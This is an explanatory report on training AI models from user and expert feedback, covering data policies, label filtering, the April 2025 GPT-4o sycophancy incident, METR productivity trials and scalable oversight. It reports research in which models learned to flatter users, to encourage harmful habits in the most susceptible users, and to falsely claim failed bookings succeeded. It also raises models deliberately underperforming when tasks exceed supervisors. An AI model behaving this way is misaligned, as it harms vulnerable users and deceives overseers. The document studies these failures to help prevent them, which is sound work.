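| Product | Personal accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI may train on conversations unless the user opts out | No training by default |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub may train on interactions unless the user opts out | No training |
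| Cursor | Cursor may train on code and actions if Privacy Mode is off | Privacy Mode is on by default for teams |

OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* lists data excluded from training by default, including data from Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces and data that developers send through its API. Users with Free, Plus and Pro accounts can opt out by turning off "Improve the model for everyone". Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate setting for additional material from a user's coding environment.

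OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if a user who has opted out of training clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. A neurologist who pastes in a patient's history and then clicks thumbs-down on one bad answer could therefore release the history too. OpenAI may also use content from personal-account sessions in Daybreak, a program for more sensitive work, even if the user has turned training off. It says this helps strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse.

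GitHub's current rule, announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), took effect on 24 April. For users on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans who don't opt out, GitHub may collect accepted or modified suggestions, surrounding code, comments, file names and ratings. It doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", but it may use private code that Copilot processes while someone is working on it. GitHub had already trained on data from Microsoft employees, and reported that users then accepted more suggestions in several programming languages.

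Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allows the company to train on the prompts, code and editing actions of users who turn Privacy Mode off. Team administrators can prevent members from turning it off, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*. A forum post titled *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)* quotes Cursor's security page as saying that more than half of all users had Privacy Mode on. The reactions that train Tab and Composer may therefore come from a minority of Cursor's users and underrepresent teams in particular.

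Employers add their own restrictions. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* allows people who work on the university's code to use a personal Copilot plan only if they have disabled training and obtained written approval. Such rules protect confidential work, but they also exclude feedback from many of the people whose judgment developers most need. When neurologists use ChatGPT through a hospital's Healthcare workspace, their corrections aren't used for training by default, though a student's questions from a personal account may be.

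Organisations have reason to be cautious. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that in one test, the coding tool Grok Build uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of data for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* reports that SpaceX, SpaceXAI's parent company, completed its purchase of Cursor a month later, on 14 August. Axios also notes that Anthropic began keeping user data from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days to support safety work, even though several business customers had no-retention agreements. A hospital may object to a company keeping its data for safety work, even if the company doesn't train on it.

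Organisations that want to contribute can choose what to share. OpenAI lets API customers opt in for a single project and supply feedback, evaluation data or the model's inputs and outputs. A hospital could use this to share its neurologists' corrections to reviews of published trials, while keeping conversations about patients out of training.

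## How reliable user feedback is, and how to filter it

A user who is free to share feedback may still give it carelessly. When ChatGPT shows two answers and asks which is better, a neurologist in a hurry may click on one without reading either. Data firms catch careless contractors by hiding gold-standard questions, whose answers are already known, among their tasks. A developer can't easily do this with users, because they choose their own questions and have no obligation to answer others.

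### Estimating attention with two unequal models

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest getting the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. People who read both answers should usually choose the stronger model's, while people who click at random will choose it half the time. Cai and Li express this as:

P(choose A) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

A is the stronger model, and μ (mu) is the probability that a fully attentive person prefers A's answer, averaged over the questions this user asks. The user's attentiveness, η (eta), ranges from 0 for someone who always guesses to 1 for someone who always chooses carefully. If μ is 0.7, a fully attentive user chooses A 70% of the time, and a user with an η of 0.5 chooses it 60% of the time.

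Suppose μ is 0.7 and a user chose A in 14 of 20 comparisons. The developer can compare how well two explanations predict this record:

(0.7¹⁴ × 0.3⁶) / 0.5²⁰ ≈ 5.2

If the developer initially thought the user was equally likely to be fully attentive or guessing, full attention is now about 5.2 times as likely as guessing, a probability of 84%. This is still weak evidence, since about 6% of people who guess will choose A at least 14 times out of 20. If the user had chosen A in 70 of 100 comparisons, full attention would be about 3,700 times as likely as guessing.

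Most users fall between these extremes, and the developer doesn't know how many of each kind there are. Cai and Li therefore use expectation-maximisation. This method starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies across users, and uses the guess and each user's choices to estimate that user's attentiveness. It then revises the guess to fit these estimates, and repeats both steps until the results barely change. The developer can then drop the labels of the users who seem least attentive.

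The users' choices alone aren't enough to determine μ. Someone who chooses A 60% of the time may be fully attentive when μ is 0.6, or have an attentiveness of only 0.2 when μ is 1. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of comparisons to estimate μ. With 50 comparisons, the standard error would be about 6 percentage points. In simulations, however, the method picked out the most attentive users about as well with an estimated μ as with the true value.

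### What filtering gained

Cai and Li tested the filter on 400 simulated users, who made about 20,000 comparisons. Simulated users chose the answer that a reward model scored higher when they were paying attention, and chose at random otherwise. Cai and Li used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on either all users' labels or only those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. Across two sets of prompts and two mixtures of users, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the model before DPO by 1 to 6 percentage points.

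The gain depended on how much the two answering models differed:

| Models that wrote the answers | μ | Win rate, all users | Win rate, after filtering | Win rate, filtering by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The same reward model simulated the users' choices and scored the results. The experiments therefore show that the filter can remove random clicks, but not that real people would prefer the resulting model.

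A developer can also deal with random clicks by collecting more data. If users guess half the time, a true preference of 70% shows up as 60%, and the developer needs four to five times as many labels to distinguish it from an even split. ChatGPT has enough users to supply these labels for common requests. Far fewer people ask how to design migraine trials, so removing careless labels would be more valuable for those requests.

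### When a specialist looks inattentive

Specialists' questions are also where the filter is most likely to fail. Suppose a neurologist asks only about difficult migraine trials, and the two models are equally good at answering. For these questions μ is 0.5, so the formula gives a 50% chance of choosing A however attentive the neurologist is. If the developer assumes a μ of 0.7 for everyone and the neurologist chooses A in 10 of 20 comparisons, guessing will seem 5.7 times as likely as full attention, and the developer would discard a careful expert's judgments.

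Cai and Li define the probability that one answer is better than another as the share of the whole population that would prefer it, so the method can penalise a neurologist for knowing more than most people. The trust values that Hosseini and colleagues estimate for contractors can do the same. Someone who always picks the longer answer may look perfectly attentive if the stronger model tends to write more.

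One remedy is to group users by field and estimate μ separately for each group. Cai and Li give the example of doctoral students in mathematics, chemistry and biology who ask about their own research. In their simulation of 5,000 users in two groups, with μ set to 0.6 for one and 0.9 for the other, the method's estimates moved from 0.51 towards the correct values.

For migraine questions, the developer could first pay a few neurologists to compare the two models. If they prefer A 70% of the time, the filter can work. If they are evenly split, the developer should try a different pair of models or keep all the neurologists' labels. Knowing users' fields would also let the developer show more comparisons to the people best able to judge them. But each of these comparisons gives someone doing real work an answer the developer expects to be worse, which is harder to justify if the question is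 about a patient.

A person's attention also varies during the day. The neurologist may carefully read two answers about a patient and then choose at random between two answers about a restaurant. Cai and Li assume that each user's attentiveness is constant and suggest that a later version could estimate it separately for each comparison.

### Noise in conversations

Users' messages contain more information than clicks but are harder to interpret. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked it to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. For the same type of task, they did this more often when the request required more scientific expertise.

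A developer who treated every follow-up as a complaint would therefore give lower rewards for difficult requests, even when the answers were good. Suppose scientists follow up on 20% of good answers to routine questions and 45% of good answers to hard ones. Judged by its rewards, the model would then seem much worse at the hard questions. The developer can reduce this error by comparing each answer only with answers to requests of similar difficulty. But someone has to judge the difficulty, and a model that can't do a task may not recognise how hard it is.

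Even a clear correction may be wrong, and the model may accept it anyway. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Kim and Khashabi, who found that models were more likely to accept an objection when it came in a follow-up message than when it appeared side by side with the original answer. Casual feedback also swayed models more than formal criticism did, even when the casual feedback gave no reason.

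If a user wrongly objects that a migraine dose is too high, the model may lower it and the user may thank the model. A developer who recorded a preference for the second answer would be training on the user's mistake. It is therefore worth having a hired expert review conversations in which the model reversed a factual claim, to check which answer was right before either becomes training data.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

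Careful users can still approve of the wrong things. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it much more sycophantic. It flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including the new reward for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changes to how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It didn't say how much each change had contributed.

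A simple example shows how adding a second reward can do this. Suppose the main reward scores a candid reply 2 points above a flattering one, while a reward based on user ratings scores the flattering reply 3 points higher. If user ratings make up 10% of the total, the candid reply wins by 1.5 points:

0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5

If user ratings make up half of the total, the flattering reply wins by 0.5 points. It starts to win once their weight passes 40%, so a developer could raise the weight several times without seeing a problem and then cross the threshold with the next increase.

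OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The results on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy. It gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

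The A/B test was a poor way to settle the testers' doubts because it relied on much the same information as the new reward. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers, and usage, so a model that has learned to attract thumbs-ups should do well on them whether or not its advice has improved. The testers' judgments were more useful here because the model hadn't been trained to please them.

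OpenAI monitored the release for two days. Late on Sunday 27 April, it tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try new versions early. In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

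Long-term satisfaction is probably a better measure than an immediate click, because some users will have found out by then that the advice was bad. But users who never find out may still be satisfied months later, and those who enjoy flattery may keep enjoying it.

Developers can also give user approval a low weight, which helps but may not be enough. In Han and colleagues' test at Meta, rewarding the chatbot for predicted hearts made it say goodbye more often, even at the lower of the two weights. A stricter rule would be to use approval only to choose between answers that a reward model trained on experts' judgments scores about equally. Users could then decide whether a migraine review should use a table or paragraphs, but their approval could not make up for a wrong dose.

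### How training enlarges a small bias

A reward model may only slightly favour agreement, but training can turn this into a large change in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this process for cases in which a user's message reveals a false belief and the model endorses it. In the ideal solution to the usual training objective, where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, the odds of agreement change as follows:

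new odds = old odds × exp(score advantage / β)

This version of the formula assumes that the replies differ in score only because some agree with the user. Suppose the original model endorses a false belief in 20% of its replies, so the odds are 0.25, and the reward model scores these replies 0.5 points higher than the others. With β at 0.25, the formula multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and the model endorses the belief 65% of the time. With β at 0.1, it does so 97% of the time. Real training usually doesn't reach this ideal solution, but stronger optimisation brings the model closer to it.

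*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* summarises research showing that simply stating an opinion reliably makes models more sycophantic, while claiming expertise has a negligible effect. A neurologist who writes "I think this drug is the best choice" is therefore likely to get the same encouragement as anyone else. If the neurologist then approves of the answer, that approval partly reflects the opinion they had already given the model.

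The same source found that models were less sycophantic when users asked a question instead of making a statement. Rephrasing statements as questions was a partial remedy, and it worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic. A developer could give more weight to feedback on answers to neutral questions, or generate a second answer from a neutral version of the prompt and ask the user to compare the two answers.

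### Models that single out susceptible users

User feedback can also teach a model to treat some people differently from others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on feedback from simulated users. Their method learned from separate good and bad ratings, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down, instead of from pairs of answers. After each round of training, the updated model held more conversations and received new ratings.

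| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | Claim success, or discourage the trip |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
| Discussing politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

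The model had already been through safety training and at first gave mostly unproblematic answers, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Every simulated user in these experiments rewarded that behaviour, which is unrealistic for conversations about personal problems, so Williams and colleagues repeated that experiment with only a small share of susceptible users. Each conversation included background implying that the user either was gullible and dependent on the chatbot or made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held even when the background didn't describe these users as gullible.

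This kind of behaviour does not show up in average results. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Reading a random sample of conversations may not reveal it either. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none, and an auditor who finds one or two might dismiss them as isolated mistakes.

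Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem during training. Mixing in ordinary safety training data didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much, even when it made up three-quarters of the total. It did improve scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

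The developer could catch the lie later by checking whether a ticket existed. Rewarding the model for completed bookings would also remove the advantage of talking people out of a trip, but it might teach the model to pressure people who were right to hesitate. Somebody has to read the conversation to tell these cases apart.

These experiments used only simulated users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the settings were unrealistic. The largest model they tested had 27 billion parameters. The results show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it happens in commercial products.

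Later research has found related behaviour in real chatbots. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a study of advice about personal relationships, in which AI systems approved of users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. Another study found high rates of sycophantic messages in chat logs from people who had suffered psychological harm. Neither finding shows that training on user feedback caused the behaviour, since ordinary preference labels can also reward agreement.

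Hired experts have an advantage as auditors here. A model usually has no information about the contractor who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on contractors in general. But it may have a lot of information about an expert user from earlier conversations or stored memories. If a neurologist has often praised one migraine drug, for example, a model could learn to favour that drug only in reviews for that neurologist.

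A developer could test for this by generating the review with and without the neurologist's history, then paying a second neurologist to compare the two versions without knowing which is which. The developer should choose conversations that received unusually high ratings and whose reviews changed a lot when the history was removed, because random sampling would waste most of the second neurologist's time. At $50 per judgment, 200 checks would cost $10,000.

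### Experts who misjudged their own speed

Professional knowledge should help users notice errors in their own field, as it helped hired experts in earlier experiments, but it may do less to help them judge how useful the model was. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 software developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. On those tasks, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

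The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger reductions, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers may still have been good judges of code, since their projects had strict standards and other developers usually reviewed the changes. They misjudged the time saved because they did each task only once and had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. A programmer can correctly judge that an edit works and still be wrong about whether asking a model for it saved time. Training on programmers' overall satisfaction may therefore reward a model for making work feel easier, even if it doesn't save time.

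The measured slowdown applies to tools from early 2025, and AI has improved greatly since then. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time spent on tasks by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (with a range from 38% less to 9% more), and by 4% for the new participants (15% less to 9% more).

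These figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up now, but considers this experiment very weak evidence of how much.

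Self-reports remain hard to trust. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. In a separate review, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because such questions are so hard to answer accurately.

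METR's newest design measures people's performance instead of asking for their opinions. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone had some AI help, METR didn't have to recruit people willing to work without it.

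To check its feedback, an AI developer could randomly assign similar expert users to two versions of a model, then compare both their ratings and their results. If the higher-rated version produced worse work, the developer would know not to trust the ratings for that kind of task. This requires a measurable outcome, such as a script's running time.

In ordinary programming, a colleague's review can provide a later check on the user's feedback. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 companies and found that AI agents made programmers more productive, but that some of the gain was lost in code reviews, which took longer, contained more comments and more often led to revisions. A programmer may accept an agent's code in seconds and leave a colleague to find a problem days later. If the AI developer records only the acceptance, it will reward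 code that the colleague sent back. Waiting for the review would give a more reliable label, though reviewers may also comment more simply because they distrust code written by AI.

For a migraine review, the developer could ask the neurologist a month later which claims they had needed to correct. The neurologist could not report errors that nobody had noticed, so the developer would also need to pay another neurologist to check some of the reviews with no reported corrections.

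## Which hard tasks expert users can supervise

The argument for letting expert users supervise tasks that are too hard for contractors has four premises:

1. Some people can tell whether the model's output is good.
2. Those people use the model for that task.
3. Their use reveals what they think of the output.
4. The developer can train on this signal without other signals swamping it.

All four conditions must hold. For example, the model learns nothing from a hospital's excellent neurologists if none of them ask it for a review, or if they discard bad drafts without telling anyone.

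### Testing the premises

A job title doesn't prove that someone can judge a particular output. Jan Leike, who used to work on alignment at OpenAI, proposes a test in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. The developer takes a real answer, has a person or a model insert a subtle flaw, and randomly shows each evaluator either the original or the flawed version. The developer doesn't need to know how good the original was, only that the flaw made it worse. If, for example, 34 of 40 neurologists notice an unapproved dose but only 5 of 40 generalists do, the developer learns to trust the neurologists' approval on doses. Leike acknowledges that people tend to insert flaws that are easy to find, so the test may overstate how well evaluators would catch a model's own mistakes.

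Experts have a reason to use a model only if it saves them effort. Suppose a task takes T hours without the model, writing the request and checking the draft takes c hours, and the draft is usable with probability p. An expert who starts again from scratch after a bad draft spends c + (1 − p)T hours on average. That is less than T only if:

p > c / T

If a migraine review takes an expert 40 hours to write and 10 to check, a model saves time on average only if more than 25% of its drafts are usable. If checking takes 30 hours, the threshold is 75%. Experts will therefore be slow to adopt a model for work that takes a long time to check, even though developers badly need their help with that work. People don't make this calculation accurately, however. In METR's first trial, programmers believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

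Even regular use may reveal little about which claims are wrong. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 claims in a set of drafts are wrong. Neurologists delete 40 of these, along with 180 of the 900 correct claims because they don't fit the talk. Only 18% of the deletions mark an error, and 60 wrong claims remain. A developer that treated every deletion as a correction would mostly train the model to leave out true statements. Asking "Was this wrong, or just not needed?" after a few of the deletions would help a lot, and the neurologist could answer in a second or two.

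The remaining danger is that other users' reactions outweigh the experts'. If 18 of 20 neurologists prefer an accurate review, but 60% of 980 other users prefer a more fluent one that gives a wrong dose, the accurate review gets only 410 of the 1,000 votes. OpenAI's GPT-4o update showed that approval from many users can move a model away from what careful testers want.

The developer can instead use the experts' judgments to train a proxy grader for medical requests. In Ye and Benton's story-writing experiment, about 7,500 judgments recovered about 80% of the gap. If migraine reviews needed as many judgments, 300 neurologists who each wrote two detailed corrections a month could supply them in about a year. At that rate, a field with 30 specialists would need about ten years, and the developer would have replaced the model several times by then.

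### Elicit, a research assistant built for researchers

Ought built its research assistant, Elicit, around expert users several years before chatbots had hundreds of millions of users. It chose researchers partly because they care about how someone reaches a conclusion as well as the conclusion itself. In 2021, about 1,500 people a month used Elicit, mainly to review empirical literature.

Ought also cared about the steps in a model's reasoning because developers can't train a model on the outcomes of long-range forecasts, policy decisions or theoretical research if those outcomes arrive decades later or never. They can still check whether each step is sound. Ought worried, too, that a model trained only on final results would learn to make the results look good.

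One of Ought's examples was the question "Was this a double-blind study?" In a double-blind study, neither the participants nor the researchers who deal with them know who is receiving the treatment. Answering the question for a whole paper requires finding and combining facts that may be pages apart. A program can split it into smaller questions, such as whether there was a placebo and whether participants could tell which group they were in. It can then give the model a single passage with the question "Does this paragraph state there was a placebo?" The model gives an answer and a confidence level, and marks the relevant phrases.

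A person can check that last answer in seconds. If the final verdict is wrong, they can also see why. For example, the model may have found the placebo but overlooked a sentence saying that the nurses knew who had received it. Somebody still has to know that a placebo alone doesn't make a study double-blind, but an expert can build that knowledge into the list of questions once, and contractors can then check many of the individual answers.

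Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, tested this way of working at Ought. They began with Elicit's existing method, which picked the most relevant-looking paragraph of a paper and answered from that. They compared the answers with gold standards, looked through a record of every step to find where the mistakes began, and then split or rewrote the faulty step. On papers they had held back for testing, accuracy improved on every task:

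| Task | Existing method | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% |
| How closely did participants follow the treatment? | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

The existing method had missed a placebo in 14 of 48 trials, each time because it failed to pick the clearest passage. The researchers designed a longer procedure that imitated their own reasoning. It identified the groups in each trial and asked whether any of them looked like a placebo group, and it also asked the placebo question about every paragraph separately. Almost all of the improvement came from asking about every paragraph, which made sure the model read the whole paper, and little came from copying how experts think.

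A much simpler program, which searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label", got 94% on the same question. It got 10% on describing the placebo, so the longer procedure was more useful there, although that test covered only 20 trials. In all these experiments, the supervisor was also a developer who already had the correct answers. The results show that visible steps make mistakes easier to locate, but not that a neurologist would find them without correct answers to check against.

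Elicit's current owners still don't rely mainly on users to measure accuracy. Elicit's *Trust at scale* describes users' complaints as slow, imprecise feedback. Elicit once hired contractors through Surge AI, but they generally lacked specialist knowledge, and experts were expensive and hard to find. The company now uses a language model to compare Elicit's answers with hundreds that people have verified.

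For a trial of the herb ashwagandha, for example, the gold answer is an extract providing 21 mg of withanolide glycosides a day for eight weeks. Elicit's answer adds that participants took two tablets of 10.5 mg each, and the grader should accept this extra detail. Elicit's staff score a sample of answers themselves to check the grader, and must repeat the check whenever they change its model or instructions. They have also corrected mistakes in the gold answers. For summaries, where many answers could be right, the grader has no gold answer and judges accuracy directly.

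Expert users still matter to this process because they supply the questions. Elicit recommends building tests from real cases where the tool performed badly, and a contractor who invents questions may never think of those cases.

### When experts won't use the model yet

A developer can't learn from expert users on a task that the model nearly always fails, because the experts will stop asking the model to do it. Suppose neurologists give up if the first three reviews the model writes for them are all unusable. If 5% of its reviews are usable, 86% of the neurologists will leave before they see a usable one. If paid demonstrations raise the share to 40%, only 22% will leave. The developer then has far more users, and the reviews they correct are close enough to good to be worth correcting.

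This start-up problem makes contractors and hired experts essential, because they will keep working on a model that is no use to them. In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike suggests the same order for training a model to do alignment research, with people first demonstrating the work and then judging the model's attempts.

Developers can also start with parts of the task. Elicit first searched for, summarised and classified papers, and Ought planned to add harder steps later, such as judging a study's methods. A neurologist may find a search tool useful even if its literature reviews are poor, and will then already be using it when its drafts become worth reading.

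The developer can start handing supervision over to users when they keep returning and their reactions agree with careful judgments. To test that agreement, the developer could ask hired neurologists to assess 200 passages that users corrected and 200 that users kept. If nearly all the corrected passages were wrong, the developer can start training on corrections. If half of the wrong doses were in passages that users kept, it should keep paying someone to check doses.

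Expert users rarely take over all the supervision from contractors. Users bring the tasks they happen to have, so a developer may still need contractors to cover rare drugs or maintain the gold standard. To add a new task, such as designing a trial, the developer may have to start again with demonstrations.

### How far human judgment can reach

Leike argues that even experts will eventually not be enough. Models can do increasingly hard tasks, but the difficulty of what people can reliably evaluate "doesn't scale with AI progress". Once models pass that limit, training on human judgments starts to fail. Replacing contractors with expert users raises the limit, perhaps by a lot, but the limit still doesn't keep rising as models improve.

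In a later talk, Leike gives some evidence against relying on models to learn more than their supervisors know. OpenAI trained large models on labels from small ones. The large models did clearly better than the small ones on a range of language tasks, but barely better at predicting which response people preferred, which is what a reward model does. Leike cautions that this is only an analogy, because people differ from small models.

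One reply is that people can judge many of these tasks if they have enough time, as when they check an extraction table against sixty trials. A developer can pay for the extra hours, divide the work among several people, or train the model to write answers that are quicker to check.

OpenAI tried the last option on school mathematics problems. It trained one model to solve each problem correctly and convince a small checking model, and another to convince the checking model of a wrong solution. The checking model learned to tell the two apart. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds per solution judged the solutions more accurately and faster. When OpenAI rewarded the model only for correct answers, people became less accurate. However, the model trained to write easily checked solutions solved fewer problems than it probably could have.

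Experts seem able to supervise much of a literature review and a lot of programming. They may be less able to supervise work on a new theory, because seeing what is wrong with it may require an idea that nobody has had yet. Tasks that are slow to check can also overwhelm the available experts, because models can produce more work every year while the number of experts in a field such as neurology hardly changes.

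Leike proposes letting AI help people judge, much as CriticGPT pointed out bugs to contractors. People could train an assistant on tasks they can judge alone, use it to help them supervise a model on harder tasks, and then use that model as the assistant for still harder ones.

Leike admits that people would soon depend on assistants whose work they can't check directly, and that a model might recognise when a task is beyond its supervisors and stop trying to do it properly. AI help can also backfire on ordinary tasks such as fact-checking, where AI verdicts have made human checkers less accurate.

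### Five tasks compared

Whether expert users can supervise a task depends partly on what else is available to check it:

| Task | What limits the expert | What can replace the expert's judgment | What expert users add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code edits | Faults that appear months later | Tests, and later bug reports | Whether the edit does what the project needs |
| Literature reviews | Missing trials, and hours of checking | Gold answers for extracted facts | Real questions, and corrections from knowledge of the field |
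| Diagnoses | Rare diseases they wouldn't think of | Biopsies and other confirmatory tests | Facts about the patient, and the later results |
| Alignment research plans | No agreed standard, and well-hidden flaws | Results of short experiments | Objections, and a decision on whether to run the plan |
| AI-written proofs | Time and understanding | A proof checker, for correctness | Whether the theorem matters and says what they meant |

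Code edits fit the four premises best, because programmers use coding agents all day and react to the edits quickly enough for Cursor to retrain its model every few hours. Expert users add the most when someone knows the requirements but hasn't written them down, and the least when good tests already exist.

Expert users can only partly supervise literature reviews. A neurologist may know of an unpublished trial that no gold standard includes, but will probably accept a review that omits a trial they haven't heard of. The developer can pay someone to repeat the search for a sample of reviews to find such omissions.

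### Diagnoses that doctors would miss

For very hard diagnoses, the model may already be more accurate than the user. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) describes a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October. On 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Microsoft's system found the expected diagnosis 83% of the time. Individual physicians found it 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

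According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), Microsoft's system works through a case in steps, simulating a panel of experts who decide what to ask the patient, which tests to order, and how to revise their theories as results arrive. In an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), another model held each case file and revealed a finding only when the system or physician asked for it.

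If the system's mistakes and the physicians' were unrelated, then in hard cases where exactly one of them was right, it would be the system about 90% of the time:

(0.83 × 0.64) / (0.83 × 0.64 + 0.17 × 0.36) ≈ 0.90

Training the system to agree with physicians' first opinions on these cases would therefore make it worse. The study didn't include teams of specialists, who might well have done better than individual physicians. A physician who would never have thought of a rare disease may still recognise it once the system suggests it, which the study's scores don't measure.

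Microsoft could grade these cases because each had a published final diagnosis, and judging an answer against a known diagnosis is much easier than making the diagnosis. In the 2025 version, a model compared each answer with the published diagnosis, using a rubric that physicians had written. An answer counted as correct if any errors in it would leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged. The model's grades agreed well with physicians' grades, with a kappa of 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for people's.

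In a clinic, a biopsy or a specific blood test can serve the same purpose. The doctor examines the patient, decides whether a test is worth its risks, and reports the result. The developer should train the model on that result, not on whether the doctor liked its suggestion. However, doctors order confirmatory tests mainly for diagnoses they take seriously, so a correct suggestion that a doctor rejects may never be tested. A patient's recovery is weaker evidence than a test result, since many patients get better after the wrong treatment or none.

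Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston in which patients will talk to the system while physicians assess them independently, which should keep the system's answer from influencing the physicians. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes an April study in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors on tasks that included diagnosing real past emergency cases. Confirmed results may therefore soon be a better guide than doctors' opinions for some ordinary cases too.

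### Research plans without an answer key

Alignment researchers have no definitive test for their larger claims. They can't yet test a plan for keeping a far more capable model honest, for example, because that model doesn't exist. Smaller claims are easier to check. A researcher can run a one-week experiment to see whether a method works on a current model, though success doesn't show that the method will keep working on more capable ones.

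Leike nevertheless thinks experts can judge alignment research more easily than they can produce it. He argues that otherwise a researcher with a good idea could not convince others, who would each have to come up with it independently. Human researchers do normally convince each other of good ideas, but they also usually believe their own proposals, whereas training can push a model towards proposals that merely look good to its raters. Leike raises this objection himself and considers it a central difficulty.

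Experts can at least reject weak plans, as METR's staff did when models designed evaluations for them. Alignment researchers are unusually easy to learn from because many of them work for the companies that train the models. They can explain what is wrong with a plan, and their willingness to spend a month on it is more informative than a thumbs-up. But their approval is unreliable when a plan has a flaw that none of them can see, so before training on that approval, a developer should insert known flaws into plans and measure which ones the researchers miss.

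### Proofs whose authors may not understand them

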